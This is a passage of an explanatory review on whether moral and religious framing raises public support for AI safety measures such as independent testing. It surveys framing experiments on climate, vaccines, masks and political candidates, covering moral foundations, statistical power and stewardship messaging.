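# Does moral and religious framing change public support for AI safety measures?

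## What framing is and how experiments measure its effect

Framing means presenting an issue so that some considerations stand out over others. Campaigners, clergy and researchers increasingly frame the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) as a moral or religious matter, usually hoping to win support for AI safety measures from people whom technical warnings do not reach. These measures are policies that aim to reduce serious harm from AI, such as independent testing, incident reporting, emergency shutdown requirements and limits on development. Whether moral and religious language raises support for them is a question of cause and effect, and most of the evidence comes from older disputes over climate change and vaccines.

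One example of an AI safety measure is mandatory independent testing, which would require AI developers to let outside evaluators examine a powerful model before release. Supporters can make the technical argument that developers' own tests miss faults and that outsiders using other methods will catch some of them. They can make the moral argument that it is wrong to expose people to a danger they never agreed to and that nobody outside the company has checked. They can also make a religious argument from Deuteronomy, which commands anyone who builds a house to put a parapet round the roof so that nobody falls off, and conclude that the makers of a powerful machine owe their neighbours the same care.

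A frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some considerations over others without changing the recommended policy. A moral frame presents the policy as right or wrong, rather than as useful, costly or risky. A religious frame supports the policy with scripture, doctrine or religious duty, and is often a moral frame too, as in the parapet argument.

Researchers also study a stricter kind of frame, which states one fact in two logically equivalent ways, such as a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate. Moral and religious frames belong to a looser kind that *Equivalence and emphasis frames* calls emphasis frames, which stress different aspects of the same issue. This looseness complicates experiments because a moral text and a technical text always differ in more than their moral content.

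A framed message can easily include a messenger cue, which is information about who supports the message rather than what it argues. If a well-known preacher delivers the parapet argument from Deuteronomy and support for testing rises, either the argument or the preacher could have caused the rise. To find out, researchers can give some people the text with the preacher's name and others the same text without it. *Endorsements vs. information* (2025), a COVID-19 experiment, similarly separated endorsements from plain information.

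A message can also contain new information. Suppose the preacher adds that outside evaluators have just found a dangerous fault in a popular model. Listeners who did not know this may come to favour testing for that reason alone. *Toward a Psychology of Framing Effects* (1997) distinguishes framing from this kind of persuasion, which works by changing beliefs. A pure frame changes how much weight a person gives each of their factual beliefs without changing the beliefs themselves. Few real campaign messages are pure frames, so a successful sermon or leaflet is weak evidence for framing until someone has tested its parts separately.

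### The five moral foundations

Much of the research on moral frames relies on moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that traces moral judgement to a few basic concerns. The standard five are care (sparing others from harm), fairness (reciprocity and just treatment), loyalty (standing by one's own group), authority (respect for legitimate leaders and traditions) and purity, also called sanctity (keeping body and soul from degradation). An argument for independent testing of AI can appeal to any of them. A care frame would emphasise the people a faulty model might hurt, and a fairness frame would emphasise that companies take the profit while others carry the risk. A loyalty frame could present testing as protection for the nation. An authority frame could stress the right of lawful government to supervise powerful firms, and a purity frame could present testing as a way to defend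 something sacred in human life against corruption.

The theory's best-known claim is that American liberals and conservatives rely on different moral foundations. Haidt and Graham (2007), in *When morality opposes justice*, proposed "as a first approximation" that liberals build their values on care and fairness, while conservatives build theirs on all five foundations. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations*, reported four studies that support a weaker version. Liberals consistently endorsed and used care and fairness more than loyalty, authority and purity, while conservatives used the five more equally. Both groups therefore care about harm and fairness, and they differ mainly over the other three foundations.

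Scholars disagree mainly about how this difference affects political opinion. Some treat the foundations as predispositions that make certain policies easier for a person to accept than others, so a campaigner would have to match the argument to the audience. Others find this account incomplete because stable predispositions do not easily explain the dramatic changes in American opinion on gay marriage and the death penalty. They credit those changes to the arguments that political leaders chose to make.

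*The moral roots of environmental attitudes* (Feinberg and Willer, 2013) found that an environmental message about purity largely closed the gap between liberals and conservatives. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) tested moral arguments on nine issues with 375 people. Arguments from loyalty, authority and purity could sway conservatives, while arguments from care and fairness could sway both groups. If that holds for AI, an argument for independent testing based on care could persuade both liberals and conservatives, and arguments from loyalty, authority or purity could be additional ways to persuade conservatives. But the sample is small for comparing political groups.

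### The randomised survey experiment

People who choose to hear a sermon about AI differ in faith, age, politics and much else from people who do not, so a difference in their opinions afterwards is weak evidence of the sermon's effect. In a randomised survey experiment, researchers avoid this problem by randomly assigning each participant to read the message or to join a control group that does not read it, and then asking everyone the same question.

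Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, set out the logic in standard notation. Let Y(1) be the attitude a person would express after seeing the message and Y(0) the attitude the same person would express without it. The effect on person *i* is

τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

Nobody can ever observe both quantities for one person. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, however, so the control group can stand in for what the message group would have thought. The treatment effect is the average difference between them:

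treatment effect = (mean of Y in the message group) − (mean of Y in the control group)

Researchers can apply the same formula separately to conservatives and liberals to get an effect for each subgroup. Suppose an experiment on mandatory independent testing has a control group, a group that reads a standard frame about technical risk, and a group that reads a frame matched to conservative values. The table uses invented figures to show the percentage in favour of testing, with the change from the control group in brackets.

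| Group | Conservatives | Liberals | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| Standard frame | 42% (+2) | 73% (+3) | 31 points (+1) |
| Matched frame | 47% (+7) | 72% (+2) | 25 points (−5) |

Both frames raise support in both groups. The standard frame adds 2 points among conservatives and 3 among liberals, so the gap between them widens by 1 point. This is polarisation, even though neither group has moved away from the policy. The matched frame adds 7 points among conservatives and 2 among liberals, so the gap shrinks by 5 points.

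A campaigner choosing between the two frames would compare them with each other. Conservatives support testing 5 points more under the matched frame than under the standard one, and liberals support it 1 point less. Backlash means moving away from the message's position relative to the control group. Liberals who read the matched frame still support testing 2 points more than the control group does, so the 1-point difference between frames is not backlash.

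A narrower gap between liberals and conservatives does not by itself show that a message works. A third frame might leave conservatives' support at 40% and lower liberals' support from 70% to 65%. The gap would again be 25 points, as with the matched frame, but the message would have persuaded neither group and reduced overall support for the policy.

### Why small studies mislead

Real effects are often smaller than the 7 points in the example. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 randomised experiments in which Democratic and other left-leaning American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. The archive is complete, so it includes the advertisements that failed. Measured straight after viewing, the average effect on vote choice was 2.3 percentage points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in the 2020 races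 below the presidency, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects outside surveys.

Differences between advertisements were even smaller. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* estimates that the standard deviation of their true effects was 1.4 points in 2018, and 0.5 and 0.3 points in the two sets of 2020 races. Common theories about what makes an advertisement persuasive predicted little of this variation. Someone planning an AI experiment would be unwise to count on differences of 5 points between frames, although voters may well be easier to persuade about an unfamiliar AI policy than about a choice between candidates.

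Small effects call for large samples. Every estimate carries chance error, and the standard error describes its typical size. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, and to reach it the true effect must be 2.8 times the standard error. When support is near 50% and each arm of the experiment has *n* people, the standard error of the difference between two arms is about √(0.5/*n*). Detecting a 3-point change therefore requires

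2.8 × √(0.5/*n*) = 0.03

which gives *n* ≈ 4,360 people per arm, or about 8,700 in all.

Testing a claim about matched frames takes more people than this, because the claim is that a message works better on one group than on another. The statistician Andrew Gelman works through the arithmetic in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). With two subgroups of equal size, each subgroup's effect is estimated from half the sample, and the difference between the two estimates contains the error of both, so its standard error is twice that of the overall effect. Since standard errors shrink only with the square root of the sample size, detecting a 3-point difference between the subgroups takes four times as many people as detecting a 3-point overall effect, or about 35,000. If the difference is half as large as the overall effect, which Gelman thinks is a reasonable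 default, it takes 16 times as many, or nearly 140,000.

Few studies of moral framing come close to such numbers, so most risk exaggerating subgroup differences as well as missing them. A study with 80% power for an overall effect has only 10% power for a subgroup difference half that size. Journals tend to publish, and campaigners tend to cite, the 10% of such studies that do find a statistically significant difference, and their estimates will on average be more than three times too large.

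Suppose the invented example has 500 people in each combination of political group and message, so that comparing the matched frame with the control group involves 2,000 people. The 7-point effect on conservatives then has a standard error of about 3 points and is statistically significant by the usual test. The 2-point effect on liberals has a similar standard error and is not significant. Concluding from these two results that the frame works on conservatives but not on liberals would be a mistake, one that the methods blog Data Colada describes as very common. That conclusion depends on the 5-point difference between the effects, which has a standard error of more than 4 points and is compatible with no difference. A reliable test of the difference would need about 11,300 people.

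### What counts as an effect

Studies of messages also differ in what they measure. Attitude is a person's position on an issue, such as whether she supports mandatory testing. Salience is how important she thinks the issue is compared with others, such as jobs or health care. Intention is what she says she will do about it, such as write to her representative, and behaviour is what she actually does. A message can change one of these without changing the others. When most people already favour a policy, support has little room to rise, which is called a ceiling effect, and salience may be more useful to measure.

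Most survey experiments measure only attitudes and intentions because behaviour is hard to observe. This is less of a problem when the aim is to choose between messages. O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, compared results within 317 studies covering 22 kinds of variation between messages, and found that the messages' relative effectiveness was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Because the finding concerns only which message does better, it doesn't imply that 3 points more support for a testing law means 3 points more people writing letters. On the overall strength of framing in politics, Amsalem and Zoizner's (2020) meta-analysis, *Real, but Limited*, concludes that framing does have an effect, but a limited one.

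How researchers ask the outcome question can also inflate a message's measured effect. *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* compared two designs, using messages about statehood for Washington D.C. and prescription drug prices. Asking the same people the outcome question repeatedly produced larger effects than asking people only after they had read a message.

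Many so-called message tests include no randomised comparison. A pollster shows people several arguments and asks which they find most convincing, and the campaign uses the winner. These ratings measure how much people like a message. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025), a study of persuasive text written by AI, notes that liking and persuasion often go together, but that making people like a message more does not necessarily make it more persuasive. In preliminary tests for *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a study of COVID-19 messages, participants rated several messages as more persuasive than a control message. The researchers then randomly assigned people to four messages. All four raised intentions to follow health guidance compared with no message, but across three studies none consistently did better than a standard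 public health message. One message had seemed more effective, but its advantage disappeared when the researchers repeated the test about two weeks later.

Asking people directly whether a message changed their minds is also unreliable. Graham and Coppock told survey respondents that a fellow legislator had accused Tony Cornish, a Republican in the Minnesota legislature, of sexual harassment. Asked whether this made them more or less likely to support him, 87% of Democrats answered "less likely", and 57% of Republicans reported no change. In a randomised comparison, however, the accusation had almost no effect on Democrats, who already gave him little support, but lowered Republican support by 2 points on a 7-point scale. The groups were small, but the pattern recurred. According to the errata to Graham and Coppock, "more or less likely" questions got the direction of the effect wrong in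 12 of 20 comparisons. An alternative question asked people who had seen the information to imagine what they would have thought without it, and people who had not seen it to imagine what they would have thought with it. This question got the direction wrong in only 3.

Graham and Coppock argue that people who are asked whether something changed their opinion report the opinion they hold, whether or not it has changed. A poll that asks churchgoers whether a bishop's statement makes them more likely to support AI testing could make the same error, and may mostly count people who already supported testing.

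## Arguing from the audience's own moral values

Moral reframing means arguing for a policy from values its likely opponents already hold, instead of those of its usual supporters. Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer (2023), in *Moral reframing increases support for economically progressive candidates*, describe two examples from earlier experiments. Conservatives read that they should support same-sex marriage because gay men and women were proud and patriotic Americans. Liberals read that they should support military spending because the military helps disadvantaged people overcome poverty and inequality.

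Arguing from an audience's own values takes three steps, and each can fail. A campaigner identifies what the audience values, rewrites the argument to start from that value, and relies on the audience to recognise its own concern in the new version.

### Identifying, rewriting and recognising

Most campaigners infer an audience's values from its politics. For a conservative audience they choose loyalty, authority or purity, which researchers call "binding" values. This is riskier than it looks, because the value that sets a group apart may not be the one its members rank highest. Suppose, with invented figures, that conservatives rate care at 5 out of 6 and purity at 4, while liberals rate care at 5 and purity at 2. A campaigner who had read only about group differences would choose purity for a conservative audience, even though the average conservative rates care higher.

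Rewriting a message to fit the audience's values is difficult because people tend to argue from their own. When Feinberg and Willer (2015) asked participants to write a message that would persuade their political opponents, fewer than 10% appealed to the opponents' values without prompting, according to *Willingness to use moral reframing* (Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, 2024). *Moral reframing* (Feinberg and Willer, 2019), a review of the research, describes a "moral empathy gap" between liberals and conservatives, and some people also feel that borrowing the other side's values is untrue to their own. Campaigners can also change more than the value they appeal to, and if the new version contains different facts or more vivid pictures, an experiment cannot show that the change of value made the difference.

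The audience then has to notice the value and accept that the policy serves it. In *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?* (2023), Kim, Hammond and Milfont showed 96 Americans three environmental messages, one each about loyalty, authority and purity. For each message, 64% to 70% of readers picked the intended value from six descriptions, so about a third chose something else.

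In the 2015 experiments, reframed arguments seem to have persuaded people by making the position appear to agree with their values. Feinberg and Willer raised a rival explanation for their own 2013 experiment. A conservative who reads about purity may conclude that the author is a fellow conservative and become more receptive for that reason. If so, the text might lose its effect once readers learned that an environmental group had written it.

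### Purity, patriotism and the environment

Before running that 2013 experiment, Feinberg and Willer had coders rate 232 newspaper opinion pieces about the environment, from 0 to 6, on how much they relied on each of the five moral foundations. Care had the highest average, at 2.47, and purity the lowest, at 1.24. An environmental argument based on purity would therefore be fairly new to most readers.

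Feinberg and Willer then recruited 308 people through Craigslist, an American classified ads website, and randomly assigned each to read one of three texts. The care text described the harm people do to the environment and urged readers to protect it. The purity text described how contaminated the environment had become and urged readers to clean and purify it. The control group read about the history of neckties.

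Readers who were more conservative scored 0.60 points higher on environmental attitudes after the purity text than after the care text, but only 0.39 points higher than after the necktie text. About a third of the 0.60-point difference comes from these readers scoring slightly lower after the care text than after the necktie text, which may well be due to chance. Support for environmental legislation, the outcome closest to support for AI safety measures, was 0.29 points higher after the purity text than after the necktie text, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The attitudes of more liberal readers did not differ significantly between the three texts.

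These estimates describe a person one standard deviation more conservative than the average participant. Because the sample leaned liberal, that person scored about 4.4 on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative), barely past the midpoint. So the experiment is weaker evidence about firm conservatives than its usual summary suggests.

The two environmental texts also differed in their photographs, not only in their moral value. The care text showed tree stumps, a barren coral reef and land cracked by drought. The purity text showed smog over a city, a forest full of rubbish and a person drinking contaminated water, which threatens people's own health more directly than a dying reef does. Conservatives felt more disgust after the purity text, and in the statistical analysis disgust accounted for part of the effect. Feinberg and Willer take this as a sign that the text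 had made the issue a moral one for conservatives, but unpleasant photographs could have produced the same pattern.

Christopher Wolsko and two colleagues (2016) combined appeals to loyalty, authority and purity. Their messages presented conservation as a matter of patriotism, obedience to authority and defence of nature's purity, alongside images such as flags and bald eagles, according to *Framing discourse around conservative values shifts climate change attitudes* (OSU-Cascades, 2016). One message invited readers to "take pride in the American tradition of performing one's civic duty", and the comparison message asked them to help reduce harm to the environment. Conservatives became more favourable to environmental causes under the patriotic framing, while liberals showed no noticeable change. Kim and colleagues report that the political divide narrowed on conservation intentions, climate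 attitudes and donations. They also report that Crawford (2018) failed to reproduce the key findings of one of Wolsko's experiments in an unpublished study that was preregistered, meaning that Crawford publicly recorded the plan before collecting any data.

Wolsko's messages combined several values, so we can't tell which one mattered. Kim and colleagues tested values separately in a preregistered experiment with 705 American adults. Participants read an environmental message that appealed to loyalty, authority or purity, or one with no added moral language. They then said how likely they were to do things such as composting and using reusable bags, and whether they wanted more information about protecting the environment. None of the moral messages reduced the gap between liberals and conservatives on either outcome.

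This null result is less conclusive for loyalty than for purity or authority. Among people who read the plain message, conservation intentions fell by 0.15 points on a 7-point scale for each step towards the conservative end of the political scale. A successful message would flatten that slope. For the loyalty message, the 95% confidence interval runs from a slope 0.08 steeper to one 0.14 flatter, so the data are compatible with no effect and also with the removal of nearly the whole slope. Even at the favourable ends of their intervals, the purity message would remove only about half the slope and the authority message about a third. Only 30.5% of the participants were conservative, or roughly 54 people per message.

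*Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (Bernauer and McGrath, 2016) reports two experiments on a different kind of reframing, with 1,664 Americans in total. Some participants read the conventional argument that climate policy reduces climate risks. Others read a justification based on technological innovation and green jobs, stronger communities or better health. These alternative justifications did not reliably change support for climate policy, intentions to act or willingness to be an active environmental citizen. They worked no better among people sceptical about climate change, the group for whom campaigners had the highest hopes. In the first experiment, some of the larger estimated effects on people who did not see climate change as serious were negative, though not statistically significant.

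Bernauer and McGrath's study found that several plausible alternatives did no better than the usual argument about climate risk. People sometimes cite it as evidence against moral reframing, but that evidence is limited because jobs and health are practical benefits and none of the texts appealed to purity, loyalty or authority. Bernauer and McGrath advise policymakers to keep climate risk as their main argument, since time, money and public attention are limited and the benefit of replacing it is uncertain.

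### Why the environmental results differ

The results conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. Feinberg and Willer asked about attitudes, legislation and belief in global warming, whereas Kim and colleagues asked about personal habits and interest in information. An experiment by Hurst and Stern (2020), which Kim and colleagues describe, suggests that this difference matters. Hurst and Stern wrote a message that drew on all five foundations and on economic liberty, warning among other things that foreign oil came from countries linked to terrorism. Compared with a message about care and fairness, it raised conservatives' support for moving away from fossil fuels but had little effect on what they intended to do or whether they wanted to learn more. This is mildly encouraging for AI safety measures, which mostly depend on the public's approval rather than on new habits.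 However, the choice of outcome does not explain all of the conflict, because Wolsko's messages did affect intentions and Bernauer and McGrath's did not affect policy support.

The messages also varied in strength. Feinberg and Willer used an article that called pollution disgusting and included photographs. Kim and colleagues used a few sentences, most of which also appeared in the plain message, and they acknowledge that their wording may have been too weak. Their test was also harder because they compared each moral message with another environmental message rather than with an unrelated text, such as one about neckties.

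Prior exposure may explain Bernauer and McGrath's result in particular. By the time of their experiments, many advocates had already promoted green jobs and health benefits as reasons for climate policy. If someone has heard an argument for years, any effect it had on them came before the experiment. Bernauer and McGrath call such participants "pre-treated", and they expect framing to work better on people who know little about an issue or have weak or mixed feelings about it. By contrast, few Americans had heard much about the purity of the environment when Feinberg and Willer ran their study.

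Some of the disagreement is probably chance, because about 100 people per text is a small sample for comparing liberals with conservatives. The purity result does have some independent support, since Kim and colleagues note that Çavdar (2021) found a similar effect in Turkey.

Another defence, from Feinberg and Willer's 2019 review as summarised by Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, is that reframing may fail when researchers write their messages badly, because a message has to arouse the right moral emotion and sound right to its readers. This is reasonable advice for campaigners, but it is too convenient an explanation of failed experiments unless researchers establish that a message meets those standards before they learn whether it persuades anyone. Kim and colleagues checked beforehand that most readers could recognise the values in their messages, which still had no detectable effect.

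A larger test was *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026), which compared 17 interventions in one experiment, with the same kind of participants and the same outcome questions for each. The organisers chose the interventions from about 60 proposals. Feinberg, Willer and a colleague contributed a message about saving America's natural wonders from pollution and degradation. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) reports that this message moved Republicans towards financial action, such as donating or committing to divestment. Another message did this too, and was the most consistently effective across all the outcomes. It told people that collective action had worked before, could work again and would make them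 feel good and connected. The purity message helped with Republicans in this setting, but campaigners could have done as well without tailoring anything to conservative values.

### Asking people what they value

In all the experiments so far, researchers guessed the audience's values from its politics. In *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) compared this guesswork with finding out what each person values, using three experiments on climate change with 3,455 participants. Two were preregistered and used politically balanced samples that matched the census, so they are better evidence about conservatives than most earlier work, which used liberal-leaning samples.

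Most liberals and most conservatives had the same top moral value, care and compassion. Matching a climate message to a person's own top value modestly improved outcomes across the political spectrum, such as concern about climate change, belief that action can make a difference, and support for climate policy. Messages based on a wrong assumption about a person's top value backfired among moderates and conservatives.

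The finding about care is compatible with the research on moral foundations, but it undermines the usual advice to send every conservative a purity message, because campaigners who follow that advice will misjudge most conservatives' values.

A little arithmetic shows when guessing pays. Let *p* be the share of the audience for whom the guess is right, *g* the gain in support from a right guess and *l* the loss from a wrong one. The average effect is

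*p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *l*

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *l*/(*g* + *l*). If gains and losses are equally large, the guess has to be right for more than half the audience. Suppose that 60% of conservatives rank care first and 15% rank purity first, and that a right guess gains 2 points and a wrong one loses 2. These figures are invented. The purity message would lower support by 1.4 points on average, and the care message would raise it by 0.4. Someone arguing for independent testing of AI who knew only that the audience was conservative would then do better to talk about the people a faulty model could hurt.

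Reinero and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with Feinberg and Willer's purity experiment, in which the purity text worked on right-leaning readers whose top values nobody had measured. Where the two conflict, the newer work by Reinero and colleagues deserves more weight because it has eleven times as many participants and better samples. Its claims about subgroups still call for caution, since 3,455 people across three experiments are not many for estimating a modest effect separately among liberals, moderates and conservatives.

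The benefit of matching a message to the audience's values is also hard to separate from the benefit of talking about care. If most people rank care first, most matched messages are about care and most mismatched messages are about something else. Matched messages would then be more persuasive on average even if matching had no effect and care arguments worked better on everybody. The cleanest test would compare the effects of the same care message on people who rank care first and people who do not. The distinction may not matter much to a campaigner, since a care message is the better choice under either explanation when the audience's values are unknown.

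### Vaccines and masks

Research on vaccination shows that a group's values can be a poor guide to how it will respond to a message. *Association of moral values with vaccine hesitancy* (Amin et al., 2017) reports a survey of American parents. The most hesitant parents were about twice as likely as the least hesitant to strongly emphasize purity, and also liberty, which some psychologists count as a sixth moral foundation. Care and fairness, the values behind most vaccine campaigns, had no significant association with hesitancy. These findings do not establish that health officials should argue from purity and liberty instead.

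The study does not support that conclusion, because it is correlational. Amin and colleagues measured values and hesitancy in the same people and did not test any messages. A parent might refuse vaccines because of a concern for purity, or might start talking about purity after refusing. Religion or distrust of doctors could also cause both. Even if concern for purity does cause hesitancy, an appeal to purity could reduce it or increase it. The appeal might persuade parents that a vaccine keeps disease out of a child's body, or remind them that the vaccine is itself a foreign substance.

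In *Persuasive messaging to increase COVID-19 vaccine uptake intentions*, James and colleagues (2021) tested messages in two preregistered randomised experiments. Some messages presented vaccination as a way to protect other people, or drew attention to what others would think of someone who refused. Others dealt with personal freedom and economic security. Messages about protecting others and about social image raised people's intentions to get vaccinated, and made them more willing to persuade others and more critical of those who refused. The effect of messages about protecting others held up in a nationally representative sample, including among the people most hesitant about vaccines in general.

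Care for others therefore persuaded hesitant people, although Amin and colleagues had found no link between care and hesitancy. Both findings can be true if hesitant and willing people care about others equally. Care would then not predict who is hesitant, but an appeal to it could still persuade both groups. Researchers who survey how an audience's values differ from other people's can easily overlook the values that everyone shares. However, James and colleagues measured intentions, and their social image messages rely on the prospect of other people's disapproval, which is a different kind of pressure from a moral argument.

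The closest test of moral reframing on masks is by Kaplan and colleagues (2023), who showed people video messages reframed around their moral values. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla report that these videos weakened anti-mask beliefs among American conservatives for at least a week. Most framing experiments measure opinion straight after the message, so a change that lasts a week counts for more than an immediate one of the same size. But Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla also list a mask study by Luttrell and Trentadue (2023) among those that did not find reframing effective, which leaves the evidence on masks about as divided as the evidence on the environment.

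### Candidates who speak the language of conservative values

The largest gains from moral reframing come from experiments about a politician. Voelkel and colleagues invented a Democratic presidential candidate, Scott Miller, and varied the reasons he gave for his economic programme. In one version he spoke of "economic justice, fairness, and compassion". In another he spoke of hard work, loyalty to country and respect for tradition, and said that putting American families ahead of big donors was patriotic. They separately varied the programme itself. For example, Miller proposed a minimum wage of $9.50 in the moderate version and $12 in the more progressive one.

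The two experiments had 4,138 participants in all. The first used an online convenience sample of 2,443 people and included a control group that read nothing about Miller's values. The second was preregistered and used a nationally representative sample, but had no such control group. The researchers measured support by averaging two 0–100 scales, one for supporting Miller and one for the likelihood of voting for him. The table shows how much higher or lower support was when Miller appealed to conservative values.

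| Participants | Experiment 1, compared with the fairness version | Experiment 1, compared with the control group | Experiment 2, compared with the fairness version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | +13 | +13 | +10 |
| Moderates | +5 | +6 | +4 |
| Liberals | −4 (not significant) | 0 (not significant) | −3 (not significant) |
| Everyone | +5 | +6 | +4 |

The conservatives in this table score about 6 on the 7-point political scale, well to the right of those in Feinberg and Willer's purity experiment. The control group makes these results more informative than most. Miller gained 13 points among conservatives compared with a version that gave no information about his values, so the gain does not depend on the fairness version putting them off. The programme mattered less than the reasons given for it. The more progressive programme gained Miller 4 points in the first experiment and made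 no significant difference in the second.

These points are positions on a scale, so they do not mean that an extra 13% of conservatives would vote for him. Voelkel and colleagues also asked people to choose between Miller and Donald Trump. In the first experiment, conservatives were more likely to choose Miller when he appealed to conservative values. In the second, the appeal made people more likely to choose him overall, but it did not clearly work better on conservatives than on others. The researchers note that the experiments may have been too small to detect such a difference in a choice between two candidates.

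Miller was also an unusually easy case because participants had no prior opinion of him and no rival answered his speeches. Appealing to conservative values may have had a drawback on the left, where extremely liberal participants and strong Democrats liked him somewhat better when he spoke of fairness, but it did not lower their support below the control group's.

Voelkel and colleagues think that conservatives warmed to Miller because he seemed to share their values, and conservatives did rate his values as much closer to their own. The researchers also consider that he may have come across as a less loyal Democrat, which would help explain why moderates liked him better too. In both cases, people learned something about Miller from the way he spoke. A legislator who sponsors a bill requiring independent testing of AI models could therefore expect something like Miller's advantage, but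 an unsigned leaflet for the same bill might not produce it, because voters would have no person to judge.

### Customised messages and one good argument

If values differ between individuals, the next step would be to write a different message for each person. AI language models have made this easy. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Lisa Argyle and colleagues used one to test whether it helps. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes the study's two preregistered experiments, which involved nearly 3,700 American adults. One was about immigration and the other about what schools should teach.

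The model always argued against the participant's existing opinion. One group read a single generic paragraph, the strongest case the model could make. A second group read a paragraph that the model had adapted to the demographic details they had given at the start. A third group debated the model over six turns, and a fourth had a motivational interview, in which the model asked questions meant to help people persuade themselves. A control group had none of these.

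Opinions moved by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points towards the opposing argument. Neither the adapted paragraphs nor the conversations did better than the generic paragraph, and the motivational interview was often the least effective. Petrova notes that customisation may still have an advantage too small for these experiments to detect. She adds that it could work differently over months or years, or when the message comes from a friend.

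This result counts against customising by age, sex and similar details, but it is not a direct test of moral reframing. The researchers checked that the facts and claims were the same in every condition, so customisation changed only the presentation, whereas moral reframing changes the reason a person hears for supporting the policy. Demographic details are also a poor guide to someone's moral values, since Reinero and colleagues found that even political ideology predicts a person's top value badly.

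Kalla and colleagues (2022) came closer to such a test in a field experiment on abortion. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla report that conversations drawing on the moral values each person had expressed increased support for abortion rights. In a conversation, the persuader can find out what someone values before making the argument, which is not possible with a leaflet or an advertisement. Conversations also take far more time per person, so any advantage over a good general argument about care would have to be large enough to justify that time.

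## Religious teaching as an argument: stewardship and divine control

A moral argument starts from something listeners value, while a religious argument can also start from what they believe God has said or done. A Christian who has little interest in the environment may still accept a duty to look after it if she believes God gave her one. But scripture and doctrine also contain reasons for doing nothing, so a campaigner who brings religion into a policy debate can't be sure which reasons the audience will take from it.

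### Duty, permission and reassurance

Stewardship is the belief that God gave people the earth to look after. Its supporters usually cite Genesis 2:15, where God puts Adam in the garden of Eden to work it and take care of it. This belief makes caring for the earth a duty, and a climate law can be a way to carry it out.

Dominion is the belief, usually based on Genesis 1:28, that God gave people authority over nature and allows them to use it for their own benefit. On this view, a law against pollution restricts something God has allowed.

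Divine control is the belief that God, rather than humanity, decides what happens to the earth. This belief removes the worry that makes a policy seem necessary. Kane and Perry (2024), in *Telling Americans God is In Control of Earth's Future Saps Their Concern*, quote the Republican congressman Tim Walberg, who told a town hall in 2017 that if climate change was a real problem, God "can take care of it".

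Stewardship and dominion are conflicting views of what people owe to nature. Divine control is a belief about what will happen, so it is compatible with either. A believer can hold that God wants people to care for the earth and also that he will never let them ruin it. She might recycle but see no need for a climate law.

*Religion, environmental guilt, and pro-environmental support* (2021) examined belief in stewardship and belief in a controlling God in three studies of 1,970 American Christians. Those who believed more strongly in stewardship felt more guilt about the environment, those who believed more strongly in a controlling God felt less, and people who felt more guilt were more supportive of environmental policies. In the third study, some participants saw a message about stewardship and others saw one about God's control. Compared with a control group, the stewardship message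 raised belief in stewardship by 0.29 points, and the message about God's control unexpectedly raised it by 0.30. Apparently, some Christians who are reminded of God's power also think of their duties to him.

### Do stewardship messages work?

Preston and Baimel (2020), in *Towards a psychology of religion and the environment*, call decades of evidence on religion and care for nature "inconsistent". Experiments on stewardship messages have also had inconsistent results, but these are easier to understand given who took part and what the researchers compared.

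The best-known positive result comes from Shin and Preston (2021), in *Green as the gospel*. They first surveyed 292 people and found that those with stronger stewardship beliefs tended to have greater moral concern about climate change, while those with stronger dominion beliefs tended to have less. Their main experiment had 588 participants, all Christians recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read one of three articles, which Pacific Standard describes in *How to Convince Christians to Take Action on Climate Change*. One used Bible passages to argue that God wants people to benefit from the earth's resources. Another used Bible passages and cited Thomas Aquinas to argue that people should protect the earth. The control group read about the popularity of baby names.

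Christians who read the stewardship article became more likely to see climate change as a moral issue, to believe in it and to say they would change their own behaviour. Shin and Preston concede that the shifts were small, and none of these outcomes measures support for a policy. The dominion article did not lower concern. In the University of Illinois announcement *Messages of stewardship affect Christians' attitudes about climate change*, Preston took this as a hopeful sign that religious messages can raise moral concern more easily than they can reduce it. That may be right, but with about 196 people per article, the experiment could easily have missed a small negative effect. In another experiment with 498 people, a passage from Pope Francis's encyclical on the environment, *Laudato Si'*, also raised moral concern.

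Dominion may be a belief that few people hold firmly. *Divine attribution?* (2023) reports an experiment in which Americans' answers about dominion were unstable, and concludes that earlier research overstated the influence of religious beliefs on climate opinion.

*A Social Identity Approach to Engaging Christians* (Goldberg, Gustafson and colleagues, 2019) reports two nationally representative surveys, with 2,544 respondents in total, in which Christians named "protecting God's creation" as a top reason for wanting to reduce global warming. A stewardship message strengthened Christians' environmental and climate beliefs in both an exploratory experiment and a preregistered replication, which had 1,620 participants in total. The message seems to have worked partly by leading readers to see environmental protection as a religious matter, and partly by leading them to think other Christians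 cared about it. Learning what other Christians care about could persuade someone who had no interest in the theology.

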